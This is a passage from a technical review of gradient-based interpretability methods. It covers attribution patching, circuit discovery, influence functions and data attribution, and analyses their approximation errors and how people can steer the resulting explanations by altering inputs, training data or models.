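where $R$ is the Jacobian of the bypassing signal and $H_{ar}$ is a mixed derivative. A head's gradient can therefore change even if its own activation doesn't. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, cite mixed derivatives, and Jacobians that can grow with depth, as reasons for not stating a curvature bound for a whole transformer.

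The formula is also limited for language models because a prompt consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker can't change it by an arbitrarily small amount. The approximation applies more directly to images, or to small changes in the vectors that represent the tokens.

### A gradient can turn while the score stays fixed

If the output is the product of two neurons' activations, $M = a_1a_2$, the gradient is $(a_2, a_1)$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. At $(2, 0.5)$ the output is still 1, but the gradient is $(0.5, 2)$, so the second neuron looks four times as important as the first.

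An input change can produce this move even if the saliency map never changes. Let $a_1 = e^{x_1}$ and $a_2 = x_2e^{-x_1}$. The output is then $x_2$, and its gradient with respect to the input is always $(0, 1)$. But if $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.69 moves the activations from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$.

Many component scores, including the head score of Michel and colleagues, multiply the gradient by the activation. In this example, that product is $a_1a_2$ for both neurons, so the scores are $(1, 1)$ at both points. These scores can't change unless the output changes, no matter how much the gradient's direction changes.

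With a linear output, by contrast, the scores can be steered without any downstream curvature. If $M = a_1 + a_2$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ everywhere. Moving the activations from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$ leaves the output at 2 but changes gradient times activation from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$. So for this scoring rule, downstream curvature is neither necessary nor sufficient for steering.

Products like $a_1a_2$ also occur in real networks. The Qwen, Gemma and Llama language models that Zhang and Wang tested contain gated units, which multiply one signal by another.

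### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment. One standard test uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and on a version with a name swapped, then inserts one head's activation from one run into the other and measures the change in an output $M$, such as the log-probability of the correct name. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one takes more than a thousand runs per pair of prompts.

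Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single backward pass. If a head's activation differs by $\delta$ between the two prompts, the true effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the patch. Zhang and Wang write the resulting error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{L}{6}\|\delta\|^3,$$

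where $H$ is the Hessian of the output with respect to that component's activation, and $L$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. They correct the estimate by adding the quadratic term, which takes one extra backward pass. For large patches, they divide $\delta$ into $K$ steps and correct each one, which lowers the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

The table shows errors for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task uses prompts like the one about Mary and John, and in the "facts" task the model completes factual statements.

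| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

For GPT-2 and Llama on the names task, curvature accounts for most of the error. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error, because the patch is so large that the Hessian at its start poorly approximates the curvature along the rest of it, but taking smaller steps fixes the overshoot.

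Curvature correction does much less for the factual tasks. In theory, averaging the gradient along the whole patch recovers the exact effect, but an average over 10 points still left an error of 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia's names task, using 35 points instead of 10 didn't help either, with errors of about 18% and 17%. If too few points were the only problem, using more should have reduced the error, so some of the error probably has another source.

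Because of such errors, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranks 27th of 144 heads by attribution patching but 7th by true effect. Its estimated effect is 0.174, while its true effect is 0.765. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The quadratic term therefore supplies about 40% of the missing effect, and higher-order terms must account for the rest.

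Zhang and Wang also tested whether curvature predicts which estimates are wrong. They divided the size of the quadratic term by the size of the original estimate and flagged components where this ratio exceeded 0.3. On Pythia-410M, they flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

### Whether the curvature comes from later layers

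Zhang and Wang attribute the error mainly to the later layers rather than to the patched component. They compared the network's curvature with the local curvature $f''(z)$, where $f$ is a neuron's activation function and $z$ is its input. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

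These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. The ratio depends on the units of the output, because doubling $M$ doubles the network's curvature but leaves $f''(z)$ unchanged. The local correction, $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$, also ignores how strongly the output depends on the neuron, so it could fail even in a network whose only curvature comes from the neurons' activation functions.

Another of their results suggests that a neuron's own activation function matters a great deal. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 6.2% when they patched after it. Both patches pass the same value to the rest of the network, so their true effects are equal. The extra error comes from treating the activation function as linear. Later layers are a more convincing explanation of the error for attention heads, because the patched head output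 has no activation function of its own.

### Steering when the error is zero

Like a saliency map, attribution patching can be exact and still open to manipulation. Take $M = a_1a_2$ again, and suppose each patch replaces one activation with 3. At $(1, 1)$, either patch raises the output from 1 to 3, so both true effects are 2. At $(2, 0.5)$, patching the first neuron raises the output by 0.5, and patching the second raises it by 5.

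Attribution patching gives all four effects exactly, because the output is linear in each neuron separately. Yet the scores change from $(2, 2)$ at the first point to $(0.5, 5)$ at the second, while the unpatched output stays at 1.

Error and steering depend on different parts of the Hessian. The error for one component depends on the output's curvature when that component alone changes, which is zero here. Steering can also depend on the off-diagonal entries, which describe how components interact. Zhang and Wang's correction omits these entries because they don't affect the result of patching one component at a time.

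Their experiments therefore don't measure manipulability. They used ordinary patches, such as those from a name swap, and measured how the output changed.

However, their method could help measure it because it computes Hessian-vector products. If the vector is $Jd$, the product is $H_{aa}Jd$, the change that a proposed input perturbation would cause in the neuron gradients. Comparing this quantity across networks, and then attacking the networks' scores, would test the curvature account directly.

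### Attacks on component scores

The nearest thing to a direct attack is CircuitBreaker, which Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) introduced in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. To find one in the image classifier AlexNet, they scored each kernel, a small grid of weights, by the average of

$$\left|w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right|$$

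over its weights $w$, where $f$ is the activation they wanted to explain. The highest-scoring kernels form the circuit.

They then retrained the network to push those kernels down the ranking while keeping its predictions nearly the same. After the attack, the kernels' ranks correlated only weakly with their original ranks, except in the layer that contained the explained activation. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about its original 56.5%. Attacking several circuits at once without losing accuracy was harder. A related attack on feature visualizations (images chosen or generated to activate a neuron strongly) had little effect on the kernel scores.

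CircuitBreaker shows that people can manipulate gradient-based circuit scores, but it changes the weights rather than the input. Retraining may also have changed which kernels the network uses, in which case the new scores could be accurate. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) also alters a model to change its Grad-CAM heatmaps, which use gradients at a hidden layer.

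Attacks on concept scores do not change the model's weights. These scores estimate how much a human concept, such as stripes, matters to a prediction. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) explains that the scoring method finds a linear boundary between a layer's activations $a$ for images of the concept and for random images, then computes $v\cdot\nabla_a M$, where $v$ is a vector perpendicular to that boundary.

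*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) reports that small perturbations to the concept images changed these scores significantly. A targeted attack raised the scores of all three concepts tested, and even random noise affected the results. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) demonstrated another attack in *Concept activation vectors*, which exploits the fairly arbitrary choice of non-concept images.

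Both attacks change $v$ but not the explained image, the output or the gradient, so they would work even if $H_{aa}$ were zero. A score that contains a gradient can therefore be easy to manipulate for reasons unrelated to curvature.

### Circuits that change without an attacker

Discovered circuits can also vary a lot without deliberate manipulation. Researchers usually score the connections between components on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts and settings in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

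In GPT-2, they measured each connection's exact effect on each prompt, without using gradients. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often about half the mean, but with attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. The additional variation could come from curvature, since the error term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ differs between prompts, but they didn't measure curvature. The exact effects don't rely on a linear approximation, so approximation error can't explain their variation. They would vary even in a linear network, because $\delta$ differs between prompts.

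They also drew random samples from each set of prompts, with replacement, and found a new circuit for each sample. Across all models and tasks, the average overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.561. Two equally large circuits with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

Changing the method could affect the circuit more than changing the prompts. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same gradient method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only 3, an overlap of 0.086 (shared connections divided by all distinct connections). The difference in size alone would have limited the overlap to 0.36, so the low value partly reflects how many connections each version kept.

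Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show how the scoring rule can change a ranking of components. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in a component's activation by the average gradient as one input gradually turns into another. Their alternative, based on conductance, multiplies each small change in activation by the gradient at that point.

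Suppose that a neuron's activation rises as $t^2$ while $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and the neuron adds the square of its activation to the output. Its true contribution is 1. Conductance gives exactly 1, but integrated gradients gives

$$1\times\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac23.$$

If another neuron contributes 0.8 linearly, both rules give it 0.8, and integrated gradients ranks the two neurons in the wrong order. In tests on four language models, circuits based on conductance were about as stable across prompt samples as those based on integrated gradients, or more stable.

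Wu and colleagues also found that the wording of a prompt affects which circuit a model uses. For GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts and didn't paraphrase the subject-verb task.

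Someone might exploit this by choosing a wording that gives the same answer through a circuit that looks more acceptable. That circuit could still accurately describe what the model did. A new sentence template is also a large change to the input, so these results provide little evidence about curvature near a single prompt.

Low overlap can exaggerate the practical difference between circuits. *CircuitSteer* (2026) computed circuits in Gemma-2-2B from two random draws of examples, and their overlap averaged 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another. It then used the circuits to build steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The vectors from the two draws were nearly parallel, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping a few connections barely changes it.

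### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against changes to the set of examples used to find a circuit. The method deletes examples at random, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components that appear consistently.

In the main image experiments, each example had a 60% chance of deletion, and a component had to appear in more than 95% of the circuits. If someone replaces one example, the replacement is absent from about 60% of the runs and can't affect them, so it can lower a component's frequency by at most 40 percentage points. A component that met the 95% threshold must therefore still appear in more than 55% of the circuits, which is a majority. Larger datasets allow more deletions, and the strongest guarantees covered up to 59 edits.

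On three language tasks with GPT-2, the certified circuits were as accurate as the uncertified ones and had 38% to 75% fewer connections. Like the certificates for saliency maps, this guarantee doesn't depend on the network's curvature. It holds if an attacker replaces a few examples with misleading ones, but it doesn't cover small changes to every example. It also can't protect an explanation of a single input.

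Anani and colleagues describe a concurrent method by Hadad and colleagues that does cover small input changes. It certifies that a fixed circuit still reproduces the network's behaviour under these changes, but so far it works only for small models. A circuit could pass this test even if its gradient scores were easy to manipulate.

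## Attribution to training examples

No one appears to have steered neuron scores by changing the input, but Ghorbani and colleagues steered influence functions this way. They made faint changes to test images that kept the predicted label but produced a different list of influential training images. However, this kind of steering can work even if the decision function's level sets are perfectly flat, and flat directions in the training loss make it easier.

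### From a training example to a test loss

Suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Koh and Liang give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and ask how far the minimum moves. If it moves by $\Delta$, the gradient of the new total loss must be zero there:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0.$$

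The gradient of $R$ is zero at $\hat\theta$, and a small step $\Delta$ changes it by about $H_\theta\Delta$. The other term is about $\epsilon u_z$, where $u_z$ is the gradient of the loss at $z$ with respect to the parameters. Therefore

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H_\theta^{-1}u_z.$$

This step changes the loss at the test example by about $u_{\text{test}}^\top\Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence function, $\mathcal I = -u_{\text{test}}^\top H_\theta^{-1}u_z$. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that retraining without it will change the test loss by $-\mathcal I/n$.

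A model with one parameter illustrates the approximation's error. Fitting a single number to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising squared error gives the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, a change of $-1.5$, while the formula gives $-1.2$. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the loss on all five numbers, and only four fifths of that curvature remains once the 10 is removed.

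### Where the test input enters

The test input $x$ affects only $u_{\text{test}}$. Let $B = \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ be the mixed derivative in input and parameters at the test example. A small change $\delta$ to the test input then changes the influence by about

$$-(B\delta)^\top H_\theta^{-1}u_z.$$

The input Hessian, which governs saliency maps, doesn't appear. The parameter Hessian does, but as an inverse. To see the effect of the inverse, let $e_k$ be the perpendicular directions in parameter space that $H_\theta$ merely stretches, and $\lambda_k$ the corresponding factors. The influence is then a sum over directions:

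$$\mathcal I = -\sum_k \frac{(u_{\text{test}}\cdot e_k)(u_z\cdot e_k)}{\lambda_k}.$$

If $\lambda_k$ is small, the training loss is nearly flat in direction $e_k$, and the formula gives that direction a large weight. Koh and Liang explain this as a lack of resistance from the other training examples. Moving the parameters in a flat direction barely raises the loss on those examples, so a single example can move the parameters a long way. A tiny change to $u_{\text{test}}$ along a flat direction can therefore change the scores substantially.

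### Steering the explanations of a flower classifier

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet. They trained only its last layer on 1,000 images to distinguish roses from sunflowers, and the network reached 97.5% accuracy. For each of 200 test images, they found the three most influential training images and calculated how each pixel of the test image affected their combined influence. They then changed every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction reduced that influence.

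The attack takes one step, compared with 300 for the saliency attacks. When it changed pixels by 8 intensity levels, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5, and the training images' influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes of size about 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

In one example, the attack changed the most influential training images for a sunflower from other sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became even more confident that the image showed a sunflower. In another, the ranking almost reversed, and the training images that had most helped the prediction became the most harmful.

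Ghorbani and colleagues attribute both these attacks and those on saliency maps to bends in the decision boundary, where a small step changes both the gradient and the most influential training example. They also describe the input direction that changes influence fastest as orthogonal to the one that changes the prediction score fastest. As with the saliency maps, this is weak evidence, because even unrelated directions are usually close to orthogonal in so many dimensions.

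### A missing term in the theory

To explain the attack on influence functions, Ghorbani and colleagues return to the single-unit model $q(w\cdot x)$, with the loss $|y - q(w\cdot x)|$. Apart from its sign, the gradient of this loss with respect to $w$ is $q'(w\cdot x)\,x$. By the product rule, a small change $\delta$ to the input changes it by

$$q''(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot\delta)\,x \;+\; q'(w\cdot x)\,\delta.$$

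Their calculation includes only the left-hand term. As with saliency maps in this model, that term only rescales the gradient, so it does not change the ranking of training examples. It is zero if the output stays fixed.

The right-hand term, which they omit, is the one that can reorder the training examples. It contains no second derivative of $q$, so it remains even if $q$ is a straight line. A model multiplies its weights by its inputs, so changing an input changes the gradient with respect to the weights that multiply it, however smooth the model is.

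### Steering without curvature

A logistic regression with two inputs gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. In this example, $w = (1,0)$ and the parameter Hessian is diagonal with entries 0.2 and 0.002. The model's level sets are straight lines, so their curvature is zero.

An attacker moves a test input with label 1 from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.05)$. The model ignores $x_2$, so neither the output nor the saliency map changes. But the parameter gradient of the test loss, $-0.269\,x$, changes from $(-0.269, 0)$ to $(-0.269, -0.013)$.

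| | Test input $(1,0)$ | Test input $(1,0.05)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Gradient with respect to the input | $(0.197, 0)$ | $(0.197, 0)$ |
| Influence of a training point with gradient $(-0.269, 0)$ | $-0.36$ | $-0.36$ |
| Influence of a training point with gradient $(0, -0.5)$ | 0 | $-3.36$ |

A training example that had no influence now has more than nine times the influence of the other one. Most of this change comes from the flat direction. Without the inverse Hessian, the scores at the new test input would be $-0.072$ and $-0.0067$, and the ranking wouldn't change. The inverse Hessian multiplies the first score by 5 and the second by 500.

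A realistic dataset can produce a Hessian like this. Suppose 992 of 1,000 training inputs are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and the label matches the sign of $x_1$ in 73% of them. The other eight inputs are $(0,1)$, four with each label. The best weights are then about $(1,0)$, and the Hessian is close to the one above. The second direction is flat because only eight examples have a nonzero $x_2$.

Retraining shows that the new score is roughly right. Removing one of the four examples with input $(0,1)$ and label 1 lowers the best value of $w_2$ from 0 to $\log(3/4) \approx -0.29$. This raises the loss at $(1,0.05)$ by 0.0039, close to the 0.0034 that the influence function predicts. At $(1,0)$ the actual and predicted effects are both zero. The small change to the input made the prediction depend on a few rare examples, so the attacker changed the explanation without making it false.

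### From the example to the real network

The network that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked is close to this example. As Koh and Liang point out, freezing all but the last layer amounts to training a logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers produce. Let $\varphi$ be those features for a training image and $p$ the probability that the model gives to its correct label, and write $\varphi_{\text{test}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ for the test image. With labels $y = \pm1$, the influence is

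$$\mathcal I = -\,y\,y_{\text{test}}\,(1-p)(1-p_{\text{test}})\;\varphi_{\text{test}}^\top H_\theta^{-1}\varphi.$$

The factor $1-p_{\text{test}}$ is the same for every training image. When the network became more confident about the sunflower, this factor shrank all the scores by the same proportion, which can't change their ranking. The ranking changed because the features $\varphi_{\text{test}}$ changed direction.

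To a first approximation, a pixel change $\delta$ changes the features by $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the first derivatives of the frozen layers. Steering therefore needs features that respond strongly to the pixels, and flat directions that magnify the response. Neither requires curved level sets. With at least two features, an attacker could move the features without changing the output even if the frozen layers were linear.

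Koh and Liang observed both ingredients when they altered training images for a similar Inception network that distinguished dogs from fish. The pixel changes were invisible, but they moved the features about as far as the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The attack also tended to push the features in flat directions, where the training images varied little.

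This makes flat directions a plausible explanation of the flower results, but Ghorbani and colleagues measured neither the flatness of the loss nor the sensitivity of the features. The frozen layers are also strongly non-linear, and over a change of 8 intensity steps their curvature may have helped or hindered the attack. However, the formula does show that such an attack can succeed without curvature. Smoothing the decision function until its level sets were flat would stop attacks on saliency maps, but it wouldn't by itself protect the influence scores.

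### How flat the directions are

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, measured the range of weights for a related score called TRAK. They took a ResNet-18 that had been trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. TRAK scores a training example by

$$\phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $\phi$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters. $Q$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training set plus a small constant on the diagonal, and it has much the same role as $H_\theta$. Its largest eigenvalue was about 270,000 times its smallest. TRAK therefore gives a change along the flattest direction 270,000 times as much weight as an equal change along the steepest.

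Li and colleagues also calculated how much the scores could change if the training data shifted slightly. They could guarantee the order of 68.7% of the pairs of training examples when they measured the shift with a distance based on $Q^{-1}$, but none of the pairs when they used ordinary distance.

That improvement comes from redefining what counts as a small change. The scores are the same in both cases, but the new distance treats a step along a flat direction as a long one. If we use the Hessian from the logistic example in place of $Q$, moving the input by 0.05 in the flat direction counts as ten times as far as the same move in the steep one. An attacker who only has to keep the pixel changes invisible isn't bound by this distance. The guarantee also concerns changes to the training data, so it doesn't cover the attack on the flower classifier.

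### Why not ignore the flat directions?

A simpler defence is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of $H_\theta$ before inverting the matrix. Researchers already use damping because the formula needs positive eigenvalues and the Hessian of a deep network often has zero or negative ones.

In the logistic example, damping of 0.01 shrinks the manipulated score from $-3.36$ to $-0.56$, while the score that stayed constant changes only from $-0.36$ to $-0.34$. But damping makes the score harder to manipulate by making it less accurate, since the predicted effect of removing the rare example also shrinks, to 0.00056, about a seventh of the real effect.

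The same conflict seems to exist in real networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) restricted influence functions to directions of high curvature in networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. The scores then predicted the results of retraining less accurately, so the flat directions contain useful information. The paper also shows that a common iterative method for inverting the Hessian adds hidden damping if it stops early, which affects the flat directions most.

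A damped score can still be accurate, but for something other than the effect of full retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Bae and colleagues, who showed that damped influence functions estimate the effect of giving an example more weight while keeping the parameters close to their trained values, a restriction that full retraining doesn't have. A user who wants to know about small adjustments to the existing model may therefore prefer the damped score, which is also harder to manipulate.

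### Does high curvature make the scores inaccurate?

A separate debate concerns the approximation error of influence functions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) attribute part of the error to high curvature of the loss. They began with the Iris dataset because it needs only a small network, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. They removed influential training examples one at a time, trained the network further, and compared the changes in test loss with those predicted by influence functions.

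For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the layer widened from 8 to 50 units. It also fell as the network got deeper, while the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian rose. In one deeper network, stronger weight decay lowered the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

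These results link inaccuracy to curvature, but a large eigenvalue doesn't cause error by itself. In the example with five numbers, multiplying the loss by 100 makes the curvature 100 times as large, but the formula still gives $-1.2$ and the true change is still $-1.5$. The error depends on how much the Hessian changes, relative to its original size, when an example is removed and the parameters move. Very curved networks may also have Hessians that change quickly, which would explain the correlation, but Basu and colleagues didn't measure this.

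Their most striking comparison may even point to flatness. Without weight decay, which adds curvature in every direction, the Hessian was singular, meaning at least one direction was completely flat, so they had to add damping of 0.001 to invert it. The influence function's estimates of how far the parameters would move were also much less accurate without weight decay, as one would expect from dividing by numbers close to zero.

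In larger networks, weight decay didn't always help. The table shows rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network and data | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, MNIST digits | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
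| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the benchmark was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Removing one of the 1.2 million training images would probably have a much smaller effect, which would be hard to detect.

### The challenge from a larger replication

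Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attribute the earlier result to too few repetitions and say the validation procedure may cause much of the apparent fragility.

They make two criticisms of that procedure. First, rank correlation can hide large errors. It was about 0.85 for an Iris network whose estimates matched the true changes apart from scale, but also for a digit network whose estimates were far off. Second, the formula assumes that the parameters stay near the original minimum, but when they retrained the digit network after removing an example, its test loss rose sharply, which suggests that it had left that minimum.

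The replication is less decisive than the number of repetitions suggests. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters, while the original study used the exact Hessian of these small networks. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression, so influence functions work well on it regardless of the network's depth. The paper's results on curvature are also inconsistent. The main text reports that the largest eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, but a figure caption reports no difference.

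Epifano and colleagues also found poor correlations for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though not for a small fully connected network on MNIST. So influence scores for large networks often disagree with retraining, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the scores and how much from the retraining.

### What recent work adds

Researchers now suspect more causes of error in influence estimates. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reviews work that attributes these errors to random initialisation, retraining that starts from the old parameters, damping, incomplete training, the linear approximation and inexact inversion of the Hessian. Several of these have little to do with how curved the network is. Incomplete training doesn't always make the estimates fail. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small digit network that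 hadn't finished training and needed damping.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed training examples in groups rather than one at a time. They trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test sentences that only the model trained on all the data handled correctly, they checked whether the ten most influential training sentences came from the removed set.

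The results depended heavily on what the model had to learn. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training examples contained the right pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other examples were still relevant. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee, for instance, might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

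The study also compared ways of approximating the Hessian. The method that ignored it was consistently the weakest, and K-FAC, a relatively faithful approximation, was the most consistent. The inverse Hessian therefore seems to make scores more accurate as well as easier to steer. However, Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and none of their tests involved an attacker.

In Sindlinger and colleagues' factual tests, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a place name followed by a date. They think this happened because they rescaled every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Someone paid for influential data might exploit this by submitting many short fragments.

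### Getting paid more for altered data

In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied such a payment scheme, in which a developer buys training data from many providers and uses data attribution to decide who gets paid. For each validation example, the 100 highest-scoring training examples earn a fixed amount. In most of the image experiments, a dishonest provider supplied 100 of the 11,000 training images and could alter them slightly, but couldn't see the developer's model or the other providers' data.

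In the Shadow Attack, the provider knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains. The provider trains 50 substitute models on similar data, then adjusts the images so that their loss gradients line up better with those of typical validation images. This raised the provider's share of the payments to between 206% and 456% of its original value. (The shares listed for the largest increase, 0.98% before and 4.77% after, actually imply 487%.)

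The Outlier Attack needs less information. The provider only queries the developer's previous model and alters each image until that model is less confident of the correct label. The provider doesn't change the label, so the submitted image is still correctly labelled. The provider's share rose to between 185% and 644% of its original value. The method also worked on text, raising the share from 0.35% to 0.92% for a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

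Wang and colleagues tested random changes of the same size in three settings and found almost no effect in two of them. In the third, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, random changes raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, while the Outlier Attack raised it to 1.76%. More than a third of the attack's gain in that setting might therefore have come from changing the images at all, rather than from the specific changes the attack made.

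### Curvature or unusual examples

The largest increase, to 644%, occurred with a logistic regression, whose level sets are flat, so input curvature can't explain it. A simpler explanation may be the factor $1-p$ in each training example's influence, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a small alteration lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.5, this factor rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the influence grows about tenfold even if the features hardly change.

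An unusual example can also gain influence by having features that few other examples share, because the training loss is flat in those directions. This second route does involve the parameter Hessian. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much each route contributed. But the score used to select the Shadow Attack's alterations doesn't include the Hessian, so the provider can profit without looking for flat directions.

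Both attacks also worked against Data Shapley, which doesn't use gradients. It scores an example by adding it to many subsets of the training data and measuring how much the model's performance changes. The Shadow Attack raised the provider's share to 286%, and the Outlier Attack to 195%. If the altered images score higher even when the method retrains the model, they probably affect the model more. In that case the scores are accurate, and the problem is paying people for influence they can create artificially.

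These attacks also differ from the one on the flower classifier, which leaves the model fixed. Here the developer trains a new model on the altered data, so its predictions may change too. Wang and colleagues prove that altering one of $n$ training examples changes the other examples' influence scores by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, which suggests that the new model will be much like the old one. But the proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and the bound grows as $1/m^3$, where $m$ is the smallest curvature allowed, so it is too large to guarantee much when some directions are nearly flat.

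Koh and Liang trained a network to distinguish dogs from fish on 1,800 images, then tried to flip its prediction for each test image separately by making an invisible change to a single training image. This worked for 57% of the test images that the network had originally classified correctly.

A developer could try to detect altered data by looking for examples with unusually high influence on themselves. When Li and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, 94% of those images were among the fifth of the training set with the highest self-influence, $\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$. They didn't test this check against the Outlier Attack, whose images have correct labels. It might also penalise honest providers who contribute rare but valuable data, since unusual examples have high self-influence even if nobody has tampered with them.

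## Changing the model instead of the input

Someone who controls a model can change its gradient explanations without changing any input. Tests check a model's outputs on real data, but the gradient also depends on how the output would change in directions in which real data never vary. Two models can therefore agree on every real input and still have very different gradients, even if both are linear and so have no curvature.

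### Adding a function that is zero on the data

Suppose that all real inputs lie on a plane $n\cdot x = b$, where $n$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the plane. Adding $k(n\cdot x - b)$ to the score changes no output on the data, because the added term is zero there. However,

$$\nabla\bigl[g(x) + k(n\cdot x - b)\bigr] = \nabla g(x) + kn,$$

so every gradient shifts by $kn$, and $k$ can be any number. The added term is linear, so it leaves the input Hessian exactly as it was.

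Anders and colleagues illustrate this with their biased bank. The bank's logistic regression gives gender (coded as 1 or $-1$) a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. Every real applicant satisfies $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}} = 0$, so the bank can add 1,000 times the left-hand side to the score without changing anyone's result.

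| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | $-1{,}000$ |
| Either gradient, keeping only the part along the data plane | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

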